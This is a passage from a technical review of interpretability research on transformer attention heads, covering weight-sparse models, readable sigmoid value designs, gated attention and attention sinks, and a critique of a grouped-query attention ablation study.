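A more drastic approach is to set most of a model's weights to zero throughout training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models from scratch, then pruned them to find the parts needed for each of several simple tasks. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with a similar loss. Removing a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance on that task.

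The circuits consist of very small parts, such as one neuron or one dimension of a head's queries, keys or values. In ordinary attention, a single query dimension has no fixed meaning because the dimensions can be mixed freely. Sparse weights remove most of that freedom, because mixing two rows of a sparse query matrix usually turns zeros into nonzero numbers. A model with a limit on nonzero weights therefore has a preferred set of dimensions, and it makes more sense to ask what one of them responds to.

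Although the circuits were compared at equal loss, the researchers report that making weights sparser reduces capability as it improves interpretability. They also describe the models as extremely expensive to train and deploy, and consider it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way. The reduced capability is stronger evidence than the other experiments provide that removing superposition hurts performance, but it is indirect. Forcing weights to zero limits every kind of computation, including computation unrelated to superposition, so one can't tell how much of the reduction comes from keeping features apart.

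There is also some evidence that the parts of these models are less polysemantic. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether individual weights have understandable roles. It uses two sparse models, OpenAI's model for writing code and one trained on simple stories, and two dense models, Pythia-70M and another trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed the test, far more than in the dense ones. However, an attention head contains many weights, so it could still do several unrelated things even if each weight served only one of them.

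*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication by a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, reproduces the main results but argues that the pruned circuits don't reflect the model's actual computations. Pruning looks for a small set of parts that can do the task, but the full model may do the task differently. If so, small circuits are stronger evidence that simple solutions exist inside the model than that the model uses them.

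### Attention values that are readable by design

Oskin leaves queries and keys alone and restricts what a head can carry. In the simplest of his designs, each value passes through a sigmoid:

v_j = σ(W_V x_j)

Every entry of the value vector then lies between 0 and 1 and can indicate whether a property is present. A second design combines pairs of these entries into "A and B" or "A and not B". Extra penalties push the entries towards 0 or towards either end of the range. The output matrix stays unrestricted. When Oskin tried restricting the output instead, so that it would always translate into words, the heads learned to produce the same output for every text.

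The effect on performance depended on the design. The conventional model with 125 million parameters scored 25.4% on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, with a perplexity of 109. With both penalties applied, accuracy was 25.7% and perplexity 113 when half of the heads used sigmoid values, and 23.1% and 146 when all heads did. The worst perplexity in any configuration was 210. Oskin describes quality as at parity overall, which is fair for many of the designs. He trained each one only once, so small differences in either direction mean little.

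Between 44 and 62% of the value dimensions met Oskin's standard for a readable detector in the favourable configurations. A dimension passes if it varies with the text and is within 0.1 of either 0 or 1 on more than half of tokens. This tests how decisively a dimension switches on or off, so one that switched on for both cities and verbs would still pass. When Oskin looked at examples, about half of the dimensions had one clear meaning, including one for abstract nouns such as "mind" and "idea". The rest were polysemantic, including one that responded to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not".

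The standard is undefined for ordinary heads because their values have no upper or lower limit, so there is no baseline for comparison. The experiment shows that a model can have decisive values with little loss of performance in some designs, but it does not show that the model's heads are less polysemantic than usual. The queries and keys are unrestricted, so a head can still attend for many unrelated reasons.

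### Gates and attention sinks

Attention heads with no useful information to move often attend heavily to the first token of a text, whatever it is, because their attention weights still have to sum to 1. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink.

Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads another way to stay quiet. They multiplied the result of attention by a gate computed at the current position:

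o_i = W_O (g_i ⊙ Σ_j A_ij v_j)

Here g_i is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If all the gates are near 0, the head writes almost nothing, wherever it attends. Qiu and colleagues trained dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, on 3.5 trillion tokens. Neither kind developed an attention sink when gated, and gated models consistently performed better than ungated ones. The researchers attribute the better performance to the sparsity of the gates and to the nonlinear step that the gates add between the value and output matrices.

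The sparse models of Draye and colleagues provide similar evidence. Attention to the first token stayed high through the later layers of the original GPT-2, but was close to zero from the sixth layer on in the sparse version. In the sparse version too, a head can write nothing when its gates are closed. In both cases, most of the first-token attention seems to have been a by-product of softmax, so counting it as one of a head's functions would make many heads look more polysemantic than they are.

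However, gates could make heads more polysemantic in other respects. Without a gate, the OV circuit is one fixed matrix, which leads to errors such as "keep in bay". With a gate, the matrix becomes

W_O diag(g_i) W_V

where diag(g_i) has the gates on its diagonal. The head can then let through the dimension for "mind" when the current word is "in", and the one for "bay" when it is "at". One head could handle both phrases without such errors, and so would have less need of a second head to correct it. Better performance might therefore come from fitting more jobs into each head. The gates in the 2023 attempt to separate rules came with a penalty for sharing work between heads, but these have none. Qiu and colleagues' results establish that the gates are sparse and that the sinks disappear, which leaves open whether each head has fewer functions.

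### Does grouped-query attention localise circuits?

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Head h in group g has its own query and output matrices, but its two circuits are

W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)ᵀ W_K^g and W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^g

In May 2026, Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, claimed that this arrangement makes circuits much more concentrated than ordinary multi-head attention does. He compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped queries, on the indirect-object task, induction and factual recall. For each, he removed heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage:

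| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The figures for factual recall use facts that every model in a family recalled correctly. The smallest Pythia model couldn't do the induction task, so its entry for that task means little. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper reports eight ablations for factual recall in its text but one in its table.

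The biggest problem is that one ablation doesn't remove the same number of heads in both families. As Venkatesh notes, removing a shared set of values disables every head in the group that shares them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 12 heads and two groups per layer, that is half of a layer's heads. His lists of the five most important heads for the indirect-object task fit this explanation, because in each Qwen model all five belong to one group. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could remove between 7 and 42 heads, whereas 28 ablations in Pythia-6.9B removed 28 heads.

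The bottleneck's location is also suspicious. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical group is in the first layer, and the same group matters most for both the indirect-object task and factual recall. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so removing the group might disrupt the processing of any text. Venkatesh's control for the indirect-object task removed a random head from a middle layer and did no damage, but a middle layer is not a fair comparison for the first. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after the same ablation would show whether he had found the circuit for a task or a component needed to process text in general.

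The model families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Pythia was also tested on completing sentences and Qwen on answering questions, and the shared sets contained 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen. The difficulty of the facts clearly mattered, because Pythia-6.9B needed only 4 ablations instead of 93 when the test used every fact it knew.

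The results show that Qwen models can depend heavily on one group of heads. However, if that group supports both name-tracking and factual recall, it is localised but has more than one function. A fair test would train two models on the same data, one with grouped queries and one without, then remove the output of one query head at a time in each.
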